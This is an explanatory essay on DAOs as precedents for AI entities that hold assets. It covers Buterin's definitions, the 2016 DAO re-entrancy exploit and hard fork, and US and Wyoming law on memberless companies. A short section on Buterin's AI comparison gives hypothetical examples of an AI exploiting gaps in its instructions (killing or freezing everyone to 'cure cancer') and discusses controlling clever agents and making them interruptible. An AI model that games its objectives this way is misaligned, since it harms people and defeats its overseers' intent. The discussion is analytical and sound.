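# The DAO and decentralized autonomous corporations as precedents for AI entities run by code

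## What Buterin meant by a decentralized autonomous organization

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is an organization in which software holds the money and applies the rules, and people do what the software cannot. Cryptocurrency writers proposed the idea in 2013, and in May 2014 Vitalik Buterin, the programmer behind the Ethereum network, tried to define it. The most famous attempt to build one was The DAO, a 2016 investment fund. It collected about 12 million units of Ethereum's currency and lost nearly 3.7 million of them through a flaw in its code, according to DuPont's *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (2017). Most of the network then agreed to rewrite its records and undo the loss. Legal scholars and writers on AI now study these years for evidence about the newer possibility of AI systems that hold assets and act without a human owner. The usefulness of that evidence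 depends partly on what the people who coined the term meant by "autonomous", and they did not all mean the same thing.

### Blockchains, tokens and forks

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together, all applying the same rules to decide which transactions count. Bitcoin, the first well-known one, records who holds how much of a currency. No central authority tells its computers which version of the ledger is right, so they decide by a method called proof of work. As Nathan Schneider describes in his introduction to Buterin's *Proof of Stake* (2022), machines known as miners use large amounts of energy to work on mathematical problems, and their owners earn coins for it. Miners often join pools, which combine their computing power. If there are two competing versions of the ledger, the computers normally accept the one with more computing power behind it. A group with more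 than half of the power can therefore reverse recent transactions, which is known as a 51% attack.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met. Ethereum, a blockchain that went online in 2015, was built to run such programs, and its currency is ether (ETH). A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. Some tokens give their holders a vote or a claim on earnings.

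A blockchain forks when it splits into two versions. A hard fork is a change to the rules or records that old software rejects, so the chain splits if some users refuse the change.

### From corporation to organization

Hassan and De Filippi (2021), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, found the phrase in 1990s research on networked home devices but traced its modern meaning to the "decentralized autonomous corporation", or DAC, of the early Bitcoin forums. Daniel Larimer, a cryptocurrency developer, coined that name in September 2013, according to a chronology by Stan Larimer, who published on the idea a week later.

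Larimer (2013), in *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed thinking of Bitcoin as an unmanned company, with coins as shares and miners as employees. The miners receive all the revenue and hold all the votes, since the rules change only when most of them switch to new software. Under the article's three laws, a decentralized autonomous corporation (DAC) must obey its published rules, never change them without its stakeholders' consent, and protect its own existence as far as the first two laws allow. Larimer wrote that such companies would run "without any human involvement" and that governments would be unable to regulate them. However, the article still relies on some human involvement. It calls for independent programmers to inspect the code for sabotage and says the DAC should find a way to pay them. It also identifies the human creators as the weak point an attacker would exploit.

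Over two centuries, industry had replaced manual workers with machines but kept the managers. In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, Buterin (2013), then writing for *Bitcoin Magazine*, asked whether a company could instead keep its workers and remove its managers, by writing its mission into code that earns revenue, pays people and rents its own hardware.

If the code runs on one machine, the owner of that machine can switch it off or take the money. Buterin proposed splitting the private key to the company's wallet among, say, a thousand computers, so that any 501 of them could sign a payment together but none ever saw the whole key. The amount of computation rises with the cube of the number of computers, which made a thousand roughly the practical limit. Larimer thought that an open-source DAC could not keep a private key, and so could not have a wallet. Ethereum later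 avoided this problem, because a smart contract needs no private key and the network releases the money when the program's conditions are met.

Buterin's decentralized corporations still involved people. In *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (2013), he described the decentralized corporation as software that directs humans, placing it between artificial intelligence, which works on its own, and software tools, which work under human direction. *Bootstrapping a Decentralized Autonomous Corporation, Part 3* (2013) applied the idea to a company that would issue one secure identity to each person. Someone would have to collect the fingerprints and face scans, and that person could invent people who do not exist. Buterin concluded that a pure decentralized corporation was probably impossible in this case, and that the best available option was a hybrid with heavy human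 support.

### The definitions of May 2014

By the following spring, several groups were using overlapping names for these things. Buterin (2014) complained in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, dated 6 May, that nobody knew what the terms meant. The essay goes through them roughly from simplest to most complex.

In the essay, a *smart contract* has a fixed number of parties, which makes the term narrower than usual. An exchange where anyone can trade is therefore not a smart contract. The parties put in assets, and a formula redistributes them according to data that nobody has at the start. For example, A might lock up $500 for a website that B will build. If A approves the website, the program pays B. If A and B disagree, a judge decides after seven days. Even in this example, the simplest on the list, a person has to decide whether the website is finished, because code cannot.

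The *autonomous agent* is at the far end of the scale and needs no particular human involvement. People may have built the hardware it runs on, but nobody has to know that it exists. Computer viruses already meet this definition. Buterin also gives a benign example, a cloud-computing service that starts on one rented server, sells computing to customers, and uses the profits to rent more servers and copy itself onto them. The simplest version could deal only with a fixed list of hosting companies. A more advanced version could work out how to rent from any company given a link to its website, and a still more advanced one could upgrade its own software. A version that could discover and enter new industries would be a step short of full AI. Buterin thought such agents were among the hardest things to create because their surroundings are hostile. For example, a dishonest hosting company might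 find the copies and replace them with machines that cheat.

A *decentralized application*, or DA, has no limit on the number of participants and need not involve money. The file-sharing system BitTorrent is one example. Some applications track their users' reputations, but users cannot sell those reputations.

Buterin defines an organization as a set of property plus a protocol by which people deal with each other and decide how to use that property. In a *decentralized organization*, or DO, the protocol is written in code, and a blockchain enforces it in place of the legal system, or at least ahead of it. For example, a company could keep its board but move its share register onto a blockchain and let shareholders elect directors there.

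A *decentralized autonomous organization* (DAO) "exists autonomously" on the internet but relies heavily on hiring people for tasks it cannot do itself. Buterin admits that this term has the murkiest definition, and he mostly defines it by what it is not. It differs from a decentralized application because it has internal capital, which is something of value that it can use to reward people. Bitcoin pays its miners this way, while BitTorrent has no such capital. A decentralized organization also has capital, but its members make the decisions, so the difference must be that a DAO "in some fashion, makes decisions for itself".

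The last term is the *decentralized autonomous corporation* (DAC), which Buterin, following Daniel Larimer, defines as a DAO that pays dividends. People make money from a DAC by owning its shares, and from an ordinary DAO by taking part in it. Buterin grants that the distinction is not sharp, since anything participants own in a DAO may also rise in price.

Buterin then charted the main kinds by who makes the decisions at the center and who does the work at the edges.

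| | Humans at the edges | Automation at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation at the center** | DAOs | AI |
| **Humans at the center** | Ordinary organizations and DOs | Robots |

A car factory with human managers and robotic arms belongs in the bottom right of the chart. A DAO reverses this arrangement, with code managing and humans doing the work. A second chart covers things without internal capital, which adds a third dimension to the classification. Without capital, a DAO becomes a decentralized application, and an ordinary organization becomes a forum, such as the G8.

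### Collusion as a feature and as a bug

The line between a DO and a DAO is hard to draw. If a few people supply all the information a program acts on, they decide what it does, whatever its code looks like. Buterin recognized that the suppliers of data to a DAC could agree to report that a payment to their own account had bought ten years of computing power, and that the program would pay.

His solution was to look at how an organization's design treats such an agreement. Both DOs and DAOs are open to collusion, in which a majority or large minority of some class of members band together to steer the organization. Collusion is a bug in a DAO but a feature in a DO, just as a democracy is meant to do what most voters want. Bitcoin, for example, is supposed to work because each miner follows private interest with no particular outcome in mind, and a 51% attack to favor one version of the ledger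 counts as an aberration.

Buterin tested this on an awkward case. On 11 March 2013 a miner produced a block (a batch of Bitcoin transactions) that version 0.8 of the software accepted and earlier versions rejected. The old versions used a database that could lock only a limited number of records at once, and this block needed more. No one had meant that limit to be a rule of Bitcoin, but Andresen (2013), in *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem*, concluded that it had become one. The ledger split into two chains. The chain containing the new block had about 60% of the mining power, so it should have won under the normal rule, but most ordinary users still ran the old software, which rejected it. Mining pool operators met in an online chat and agreed to move their machines to the weaker chain, which overtook the other after about six hours.

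By the essay's test, this was a deliberate 51% attack that the community regarded as legitimate, which made Bitcoin a decentralized organization (DO). Because such events are rare, Buterin preferred to call Bitcoin a DAO "with an imperfection in its implementation of autonomy".

That verdict seems generous given the chat logs. *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, goes through them minute by minute. A handful of developers chose the branch. One pool, BTC Guild, had between 20% and 30% of all mining power, and its operator told the developers it could put the old chain back in the majority single-handedly, but wanted confirmation first. They confirmed two minutes later, less than forty minutes after one of them had first used the words "accidental hardfork". So the agreement Buterin describes among the pools was in practice a decision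 by a few programmers, which one large pool could carry out at its own expense.

Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013) held that Bitcoin would have carried on without intervention, with some inconvenience to people who had to upgrade. Princeton CITP attributes that view to Buterin and disputes it. Many miners left their machines unattended, so the split could have lasted days, and in the meantime thieves could have spent the same coins once on each chain. One user did this with about $10,000 to prove a point. The way the software worked supports the Princeton account. Old software would have kept rejecting the larger chain however long it grew, so the split could end only if people moved the miners back or got everyone else to upgrade. On that reading, the human part of Bitcoin was more than an imperfection, because the system relied on it when the code failed.

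A small number of pools and large miners held more than 70% of mining power. Bitcoin Magazine acknowledged the wider worry that a group able to repair the ledger might also be able to reverse a theft or block someone's payments. It replied that individual miners can leave a pool almost instantly if the operator misbehaves. That is a real check, but it also relies on people to act.

### How well the definitions hold

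The collusion test is useful because it accounts for the power people keep over an organization run by code. The test depends on what the participants would regard as cheating, so nobody can establish whether something is a DAO by reading its program. Autonomy of this kind is a convention that lasts as long as people keep to it. The same action by the same majority is an attack if the community objects and governance if it approves, and in March 2013 people could tell which it was only afterward. Buterin compares this to the difference between a gang that collects a tax and a government that does.

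The test also doesn't deal with the data problem, which can arise without any conspiracy. Buterin had worked through an example the year before. In it, Bitcoin issues more coins whenever its price rises. The price is taken to be the median of what miners report, and reports too far from the median are penalized. The true price is $114, and reports from $113 to $115 escape the penalty. Each miner gains from new coins, so each reports $115. The median rises, $116 becomes safe to report, and the reports climb until the currency collapses in hyperinflation. This happens even though the code works perfectly and the miners never communicate. The temperature in Berlin would be much safer to collect this way, since hardly anyone gains by misreporting it. How autonomous a program is therefore depends a good deal on who profits from the data it accepts.

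The Ethereum white paper, which Buterin wrote in late 2013, defines a DAO as an entity whose members or shareholders have the right to spend its funds and modify its code (quoted in Hassan and De Filippi). Under the 2014 test, that is a DO rather than a DAO, because the members are supposed to band together and direct it. Most later organizations called DAOs, including The DAO, are also DOs by this test, because their token holders vote on what to do with the money. In January 2026 Buterin was still asking for a different design. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports his complaint that token voting is inefficient and open to capture.

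*Do you need a DAO?* (2024) reviews the literature and finds that early definitions, such as Buterin's, stress reliance on individuals, while later ones move toward complete automation. DAOs themselves have not made the same shift, and *Decentralized Organizations* (2025) concludes that their autonomy and decentralization are both mainly aspirations. Descriptions of The DAO as software that ran itself probably apply the later definition to an earlier organization.

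The most important distinction in Buterin's chart for a comparison with AI is between a DAO, which needs people at its edges, and an AI, which does not. The miners and data suppliers who might corrupt a DAO can also rescue it, as they rescued Bitcoin, because it cannot run without them. The self-copying cloud service has no such people inside it. Its customers and hosting providers may cheat it or cut it off, but they need not know what they are dealing with. An AI agent that pays its own bills from its own wallet is closer to that service than to anything Buterin called a DAO.

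## The DAO's exploit and the decision to overrule its code

The DAO was an investment fund without fund managers. Slock.it, a small blockchain company, had been developing the underlying software in the open since June 2015, and its employee Christoph Jentzsch published a white paper in March 2016, according to DuPont. The program went live on Ethereum on 30 April. Over the next four weeks it sold about 1.15 billion tokens for some 12 million ether, which was roughly 15% of all ether in existence and worth about $150 million at the time.

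### How The DAO worked

Three of the fund's critics, Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016), explained its pricing rules in *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on “The DAO”*. For the first two weeks, 100 tokens cost 1 ether, and the price then rose in steps to 1.5 ether. Anything a late buyer paid above 1 ether per 100 tokens went into a separate account, the extra balance, which buyers could not withdraw until the fund had spent an equal amount on investments.

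Anyone who wanted money from the fund submitted a proposal, and token holders voted on it for at least two weeks, with votes weighted by tokens. A proposal passed if most votes were in favor and enough tokens were voted, from 20% for small proposals up to 53% for the largest. Before the vote, the proposer's address had to be on a list that the curators controlled. Slock.it had chosen eleven curators, and any five could act together. They were supposed to keep out malicious proposals, not judge whether an investment would make money. They mainly guarded against a bloc with 53% of the votes paying itself the entire fund.

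The curators slightly complicate The DAO's status as a decentralized organization (DO) under Buterin's collusion test. Majorities were meant to pick investments, but a majority that emptied the fund would have been attacking it, and the design relied on the curators to tell the difference.

To withdraw ether, a holder had to "split" from the fund by making a special proposal that named a new curator, normally the holder. After seven days, whatever the result of the vote, the holder could call a function named splitDAO, which moved the holder's share of the ether into a new "child DAO" running the same code. The child had its own 27-day creation period, so leaving took 34 days. Holders who wanted to leave sooner could sell their tokens on an exchange.

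### Warnings before the attack

Mark and colleagues asked the curators on 26 May to approve no proposals until The DAO had repaired its rules. Their seven concerns were about incentives. For example, holders who voted could not split or sell until the voting ended, so anyone who disliked a proposal did better to leave than to vote no. Yes votes would therefore come in early while the opposition stayed quiet, and a large holder could push a bad proposal through at the last minute. The web version, Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016), describes one investor who had put in 888,888 ether and already held 7.7% of the votes. A small proposal needed yes votes from just over 10% of tokens, so this investor needed allies with only about 2.3% more to pass one.

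The critics also described a "stalking" attack on people who were leaving. Splits were public, so an attacker could buy 53% of someone's child DAO while it was still open to investors and block the owner from withdrawing the money.

The attacker in June used a different flaw, called re-entrancy, in which one program calls another and the second calls the first again before the first has finished. Programmers already knew about this flaw too. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, recalls that a colleague, Andrew Miller, warned of it in August 2014. According to WithSecure (2016), Stephan Tual of Slock.it wrote on 12 June 2016 that a similar project had the bug but The DAO was not at risk. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, reports that the developers had even corrected the pattern in a planned update to the function that the attacker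 was about to use.

A moratorium on proposals would probably not have prevented the attack by itself, since the attacker used the exit. It might have allowed time to install the corrected code, although The DAO was not easy to update.

### The exploit, step by step

Sirer compares the flaw to a cash machine that checks a customer's balance, pays out the money, and only then deducts it. That order is harmless unless the customer can withdraw again before the deduction.

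The split function worked out how much ether to move with a simple formula, which Daian quotes from the code:

ether moved = caller's tokens × ether in the fund ÷ total tokens

The function used the fund's ether and total tokens as recorded for that split, so these two numbers stayed the same however often anyone called it. It then did three things in order:

1. It moved the ether to the child DAO.
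2. It sent the caller any earnings the fund owed.
3. It set the caller's token balance to zero.

The second step was dangerous because the caller on Ethereum can itself be a smart contract, and sending it a payment makes its code run. When the attacker's contract received the payment, it called the split function again. The first call had not yet reached its third step, so the balance was still full and the second call moved the same amount of ether.

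Suppose a holder has 1,000 tokens, which entitle the holder to 10 ether, and arranges for the function to pay 30 times.

| Stage | Token balance on record | Ether moved | Total moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Call 2 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Call 30 | 1,000 | 10 | 300 |
| All calls finish | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The holder leaves with 300 ether, of which 290 belonged to other people. If the function had set the balance to zero before paying, the second call would have paid nothing. On 17 June the attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, worth $50 million to $60 million and roughly a third of the fund.

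### The counter-drain and the abandoned soft fork

The stolen ether was now in a child DAO, so the attacker also had to wait out the 27-day creation period and would then need a vote inside the child DAO to withdraw it. The creation period existed to give a new fund time to collect investors, but it became the main safeguard largely by accident. It also trapped honest holders. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) pointed out on the day of the attack that every child DAO had the same flaw, so the attacker could follow people who split and rob them there.

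A group of friendly hackers responded by using the same exploit to drain the rest of the fund, originally worth about $100 million, into a "Whitehat DAO". They did not wait for the token holders to vote, which would have taken at least two weeks. Griff Green, Slock.it's community manager and a co-founder of the group, says in Security Alliance's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) that it secured 10% of all ether. Hacking Distributed (2016) calculated on 28 June that this ether could repay investors only about 70% of what they had put in.

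On the day of the attack, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) had proposed a soft fork to deal with the other 30%. A soft fork tightens a blockchain's rules in a way that old software still accepts. Under this one, miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) described how miners would vote on it. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and miners can adjust the limit on how much gas fits into a block. Supporters would lower the limit from 4.7 million, and the freeze would begin if it was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000.

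Many miners did not vote on the soft fork. In the forum thread *DAO soft fork voting on Ethpool & Ethermine* (2016), a user of one mining pool counted about 19% of the pool's computing power in favor and 75% not voting. The pool's operator had already announced that it would back the soft fork.

The plan failed because it would have let attackers use miners' computing power without paying for it. Users normally pay miners for every computation, even one that fails. Under the soft fork, an attacker could send a program that did a huge amount of work and touched the stolen funds only in its last line. Miners would have to run the whole program, discover that it broke the new rule, and discard it without collecting a fee. They could not filter out such programs in advance, because in general there is no way to know what a program will do without running it. Hacking Distributed warned that an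 attacker could fill the blockchain with empty blocks at almost no cost. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, rated both the likelihood and the severity of the problem as high, and the developers dropped the plan.

### The vote and the hard fork

That left two options, a hard fork or no action. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. An online poll called Carbonvote would determine whether Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum, adopted the fork by default, but users could still choose the other option.

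The poll weighted votes by ether, so a holder with $100 of ether counted for 100 times as much as a holder with $1, as a commenter under AVC's *Hard Forks* explained. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* gave the result as 87% in favor, and *Ethereum Block 1,920,000* puts it at over 85%. Both figures are shares of the ether that voted, so they cannot show that most holders agreed, and neither comes with a turnout figure. The announcement also left little time for a campaign, because Geth's developers were to count the votes 26,000 blocks before the fork, which at the network's speed was about a day after Wilcke's post. The mining pool's figures suggest that a large majority of votes could come from a small part of the community.

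People's actions afterward are better evidence of support. The fork took effect on 20 July with roughly 85% of miners on the new chain, according to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016). It moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the friendly hackers' child DAOs into a refund contract, where holders could exchange 100 tokens for 1 ether. CoinDesk reported that within six hours holders had withdrawn about 43% of the money in 1,188 transactions.

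The fork left every past transaction in place, including the attacker's withdrawals, though press accounts often describe it as rolling back the ledger. Buterin calls the fork an "irregular state change". It added a transfer that no rule of The DAO or of Ethereum had allowed until users installed software that made an exception for it.

### Ethereum Classic

Some miners and users kept following the old rules. Their version of the blockchain became Ethereum Classic, with its own currency, ETC. They argued that the fault was in one badly written program, so the network had no reason to intervene. Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence promised a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference".

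Opponents of the fork also complained that its influential supporters had invested in The DAO and so stood to get their own money back, as Morris (2016) reported in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum’s Epic Fail*. This is a serious objection to a poll weighted by wealth, especially since The DAO had held a large share of all ether.

Everyone who owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both chains, as Buterin (2016) told users in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. The ether from The DAO was an exception. Ethereum Classic had no refund transfer, so on that chain the attacker kept the stolen third and the friendly hackers still held most of the rest. In September 2016 Morris put the attacker's holdings at about 5% of all ETC, worth around $7 million. The attacker therefore still profited, though much less than without the fork. The Ethereum Foundation backed the new chain, and by 2026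 Ethereum Classic was worth far less than 1% of Ethereum's value, according to Sirer.

### The unclaimed ether

The refund contract did not cover every case, such as that of some late buyers who had paid into the extra balance. The curators took charge of these leftover funds. A blog post from shortly after the hack promised that anything unclaimed after 31 January 2017 would go toward smart contract security. DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security* reports that almost everyone forgot about this until a pseudonymous researcher called Fade found the post while looking through old contracts.

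Green, still one of the curators, announced in January 2026 that the money would go to that purpose. Describing the plan for a talk in February, Green put the leftover sum at over 70,000 ether. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) describes a fund that would keep 69,420 ether as an endowment, earn about $8 million a year by staking it (locking it up to help run the network), and spend the earnings on grants. Seven curators, including Buterin, would oversee the fund and honor old claims indefinitely. Until then, six volunteers had informally held the keys to what had become a nine-figure sum. The people who overruled the code had thus left the money's owners dependent on the volunteers' honesty for almost ten years.

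### Did the attacker steal anything?

Soon after the attack, a letter circulated from someone who claimed to be the attacker and to have taken the ether rightfully. The reasoning, which people often shorten to "code is law", has three premises:

1. The DAO's code set the terms on which people invested.
2. The code permitted the withdrawals.
3. Taking what the terms permit is not theft.

The first premise is more plausible than one might expect. Hacking Distributed, though critical of The DAO, questioned on 17 June whether the event was a hack at all. The DAO had no separate specification of what it was meant to do, and its code had hardly any comments, so the code itself set the terms, and the attacker had understood them best. The post argued that if the attacker had lost money by mistake, the developers would have kept it and called this the new world of programmable money.

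However, the code itself is evidence of the split's purpose. It calculates a proportional share and then sets the balance to zero, which makes no sense if holders may take their share thirty times. Both critics and developers also described the split as a way for holders to withdraw their own money. So investors probably did agree to be bound by the code, but based on a shared understanding of what it did.

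Treating code as the whole agreement has a further problem. The DAO ran on Ethereum, whose rules are whatever its users' software enforces, and after 20 July that software gave the money back. We therefore cannot use "code is law" to decide which of the two chains was the lawful one. Defenders of Ethereum Classic might answer that the fork's code listed particular accounts by address, which makes it a verdict on one case rather than a law. I think that is a fair criticism of the fork, but it depends on an idea of what laws should be like that is not found in any code.

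The second premise is true if "permitted" means that the program carried out the withdrawals. The attacker forged no signatures, and Ethereum itself worked correctly. But a faulty cash machine also "permits" a customer to empty it in this sense, and few people would conclude that the customer owns the cash. A bank, however, has written terms outside the machine. The first premise was meant to settle whether The DAO had any such terms, so the second adds little on its own.

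The friendly hackers took about twice as much as the attacker, by the same method and without a vote. Hardly anyone saw the two drains as equally legitimate, because the friendly hackers meant to return the money. But the code contained nothing about that intention, so the drains were equally legitimate if the code's permission is all that matters.

The argument therefore works mainly against people who had said that code could replace every other kind of agreement. A better case against the fork, which holds even if the attacker was a thief, is that a majority that can take back stolen money can also take other money. Hacking Distributed asked how smart contracts would then be any better than paper ones.

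### Buterin's comparison with AI

Two days after the attack, Buterin's *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016) defined theft from a smart contract as a difference between implementation and intent. If the two are identical, any apparent theft is a donation. But people cannot write down their intentions completely. A rule that nobody should be able to take 10,000 ether from a DAO, for example, would also prevent the DAO from paying someone 10,000 ether for useful work. An exception for approved payments would require a definition of genuine approval, and so on.

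Buterin took this point from AI safety research, where it is known as complexity of value. An AI told to cure cancer might find that killing everyone is the surest way. If its designers forbid killing, it might freeze everyone instead. Each correction leaves some case the designers did not think of, and a capable enough system will find it.

In an essay of 4 July, Buterin argued that blockchain and existential-risk researchers were working on much the same problem of how to control something complex and clever with something simple and fixed. Buterin described smart contracts as agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150, and AI safety as the same problem with IQs of 150 and 6,000.

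The remedies in the two essays are practical, and The DAO gives some evidence about each.

- **Delays.** Buterin credited the waiting period with making the rescue possible. It did, but it also kept honest investors inside a fund that they knew was unsafe.
- **Limited powers for curators.** Some developers were designing curators who could rescue an organization from an attack but could not do much damage themselves. Buterin saw a likeness to research on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. The DAO's curators could block proposals, which was no help against an attacker who did not need one.
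- **Formal verification.** This means proving mathematically that a program has some property, for example that nobody can take a certain action in less than seven days. Such a proof could have ruled out the re-entrancy bug. Buterin warned that nobody can prove a program "fair", and that a long enough list of fairness conditions might itself have a bug.
- **Redundant implementations.** If different teams write the same component separately, they are less likely to make the same mistake. Ethereum already had several independent programs for running its network, and all of them carried out The DAO's faulty instructions perfectly. Redundancy would have had to apply to the contract itself.

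On the day of the attack, Buterin also advised developers to hold no more than about $10 million in most contracts until they had better tools. That cap would have limited the loss even if no one had foreseen the bug.

The comparison with AI is useful but limited. The DAO had no goals of its own. Its code was a simple rule, and a clever outsider searched it for a gap. In the cancer example, the system that carries out the instruction also finds the gap, so there is no separate attacker to keep out. People also may not have to control an AI with something as simple and rigid as a smart contract. They might be able to keep adjusting its aims, which The DAO's investors could not do with its code.

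Repairing an AI model also differs from repairing The DAO's code. Anyone could read that code, and once programmers understood the attack, they could identify the lines that were in the wrong order and swap them. Present-day AI models learn their behavior from data and store it in billions of numbers, so if a model learns the wrong goal, programmers can't fix it by reordering lines of code.

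## Whether the law allows an organization without human owners

Slock.it never registered The DAO as a company, so nobody could look up its owners. People often call such an organization ownerless, a word that covers several situations. In the first, a program keeps running and paying its own bills although nobody controls it, and no law has to permit this. In the second, a company has no human members, and company law determines whether it can exist. In the third, software itself would have legal personhood and could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name without a company. US law has not given software that status, and Utah forbade it by statute in 2024. Most of the legal argument is about companies because a company already has legal personhood, which a program that controls the company can use.

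### DAOs with no legal form

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, published a report on The DAO in July 2017. It treated the fund as an unincorporated organization, which securities law covers even if there is no registered company. The SEC then applied the Supreme Court's *Howey* test from 1946, under which people have bought a security if they invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the managerial efforts of others.

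Reliance on others' managerial efforts was the hardest element to establish, because the token holders voted on investments themselves. The SEC still found that buyers relied on Slock.it, its founders and the curators. Slock.it had written the code and chosen the curators, who screened proposals, and its founders stepped in to deal with the attack. The token holders were scattered and mostly pseudonymous, so they could hardly act together to exercise control. The SEC concluded that automating some of an organization's functions does not take people's conduct outside securities law, but it brought no charges. Its finding about the curators is more debatable, because The DAO collapsed before it funded any projects.

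In later cases, courts had to decide what a DAO is when someone sues it. A company called bZeroX ran software for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In August 2021 it handed control of the software to a DAO, first called bZx DAO and later Ooki DAO. One of the company's founders presented this to the community as protection against regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, sued the DAO in September 2022. It delivered the court papers through a help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its forum.

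In December 2022, Judge William Orrick rejected industry groups' argument that a DAO is a technology and cannot be sued. California law recognizes an unincorporated association where two or more persons join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, and token holders who voted on how to run the business met that definition. Orrick also had the CFTC deliver the papers to the two founders because they were token holders it could identify. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542 and an order to shut down the website. A default judgment is weaker precedent than a contested one, although Orrick had considered the industry groups' arguments before letting the case proceed.

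In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, users of the same DAO sued after a thief tricked a developer with a phishing email and took about $55 million. In March 2023 Judge Larry Burns, another federal judge in California, let them proceed on a different theory, that the DAO was a general partnership. US law presumes a partnership when two or more people carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they never meant to form one. The label matters to token holders because each general partner is personally liable for all of the partnership's debts, whereas the CFTC's judgment applied only to the DAO.

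Judge Vince Chhabria made a finer distinction in November 2024, in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. Lido stakes ether for its customers, and a man who had bought its tokens sued after they lost value. Chhabria held that, on the facts alleged, Lido DAO was a general partnership and three investment firms (Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly) could be partners, because the plaintiff alleged that they helped run it. He dismissed a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, whose alleged role was much smaller. On this reasoning, someone who only holds tokens is not automatically a partner. Both partnership rulings came early in their cases, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's facts are true, so neither finally settled what a DAO is.

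These courts therefore do not treat a DAO as ownerless just because it is unregistered. They look for people who share control, and may hold them liable for more than ordinary shareholders would be. But an association or a partnership needs at least two persons. If one program held every token, there would be neither, and a victim would have to look for whoever built or launched the program.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has ruled on software that nobody controlled. Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency deposits to hide where they came from. In 2020 its developers and more than a thousand volunteers permanently removed anyone's power to alter its main contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022 because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. The sanctions statute allows the government to block foreign persons' property, but in *Van Loon v. Department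 of the Treasury* (November 2024), the court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody can own them. An owner can normally keep other people from using a thing, and not even the developers could keep anyone from using these contracts.

The holding that the Treasury could not treat the software as anyone's property interprets one statute and covers only contracts that nobody can change. It does not make the software an owner of anything. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the next month a district court in Texas barred it from enforcing them. Prosecutors could still pursue a person who had helped to build and run the service. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other charges.

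### Statutes that give DAOs a legal form

Token holders can avoid a partner's unlimited liability by registering their organization, usually as a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners, called members, normally risk only what they put in. A contract called the operating agreement sets most of the company's internal rules.

Wyoming and the Marshall Islands let code manage an organization but leave its ownership with people. Since 2021 Wyoming has let a DAO register as an LLC managed by either its members or an algorithm. The LLC must have at least one member, and an agent in the state to receive legal papers. An algorithm may manage it only if someone can update the underlying smart contracts, so software as unchangeable as Tornado Cash would not qualify. The company dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. In 2024 Wyoming added a form for nonprofit DAOs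 with at least 100 members. A 2022 Marshall Islands act also allows management by algorithm, but requires a local agent and identity checks on anyone with at least a quarter of the voting rights.

### Bayern's company without members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2014) proposed removing the owners too. The essay appeared in April 2014, a month before Buterin's definitions. Its main example, a program that stores backup copies for customers and pays for its own computing in bitcoin, resembles the self-copying cloud service Buterin described. Bayern suggested that software could also run a network of vending machines by paying people to install and refill them. Such a program can already hold money, and a company would also let it make contracts, open a bank account and hire a lawyer if someone sued.

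In 1986, long before Bitcoin, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that had no owners because it had bought back all its own shares. Bayern found a simpler route in the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted. Under the act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. A short gap can arise innocently, as when the last parent in a family's LLC has died and the children have not yet chosen to join. But an operating agreement can override most of the act's rules, and this one is not on the list of exceptions, so an agreement could apparently let an LLC continue without members. Bayern conceded that the omission might be an oversight.

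A follow-up article by Bayern, from 2015, set out the procedure:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a particular program determines. The agreement also has to override the 90-day rule.
3. The person withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.
4. The LLC continues to exist, and the program's decisions count as the company's own.

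The LLC is the legal person, and the software controls it without ever becoming a legal person itself, though someone doing business with the company might not notice the difference. Bayern argued that a single willing state would be enough, because US courts generally decide questions about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was organized.

That answers the objection that many states' statutes dissolve a memberless company, at least while one state leaves the gap open. It does not help if judges reject Bayern's reading of the gap, and Matthew Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) argues that they would. LLC statutes assume throughout that a company has members, and a judge could reasonably see the 90-day rule as time for heirs to sort out their affairs, not as permission to run a company without members forever.

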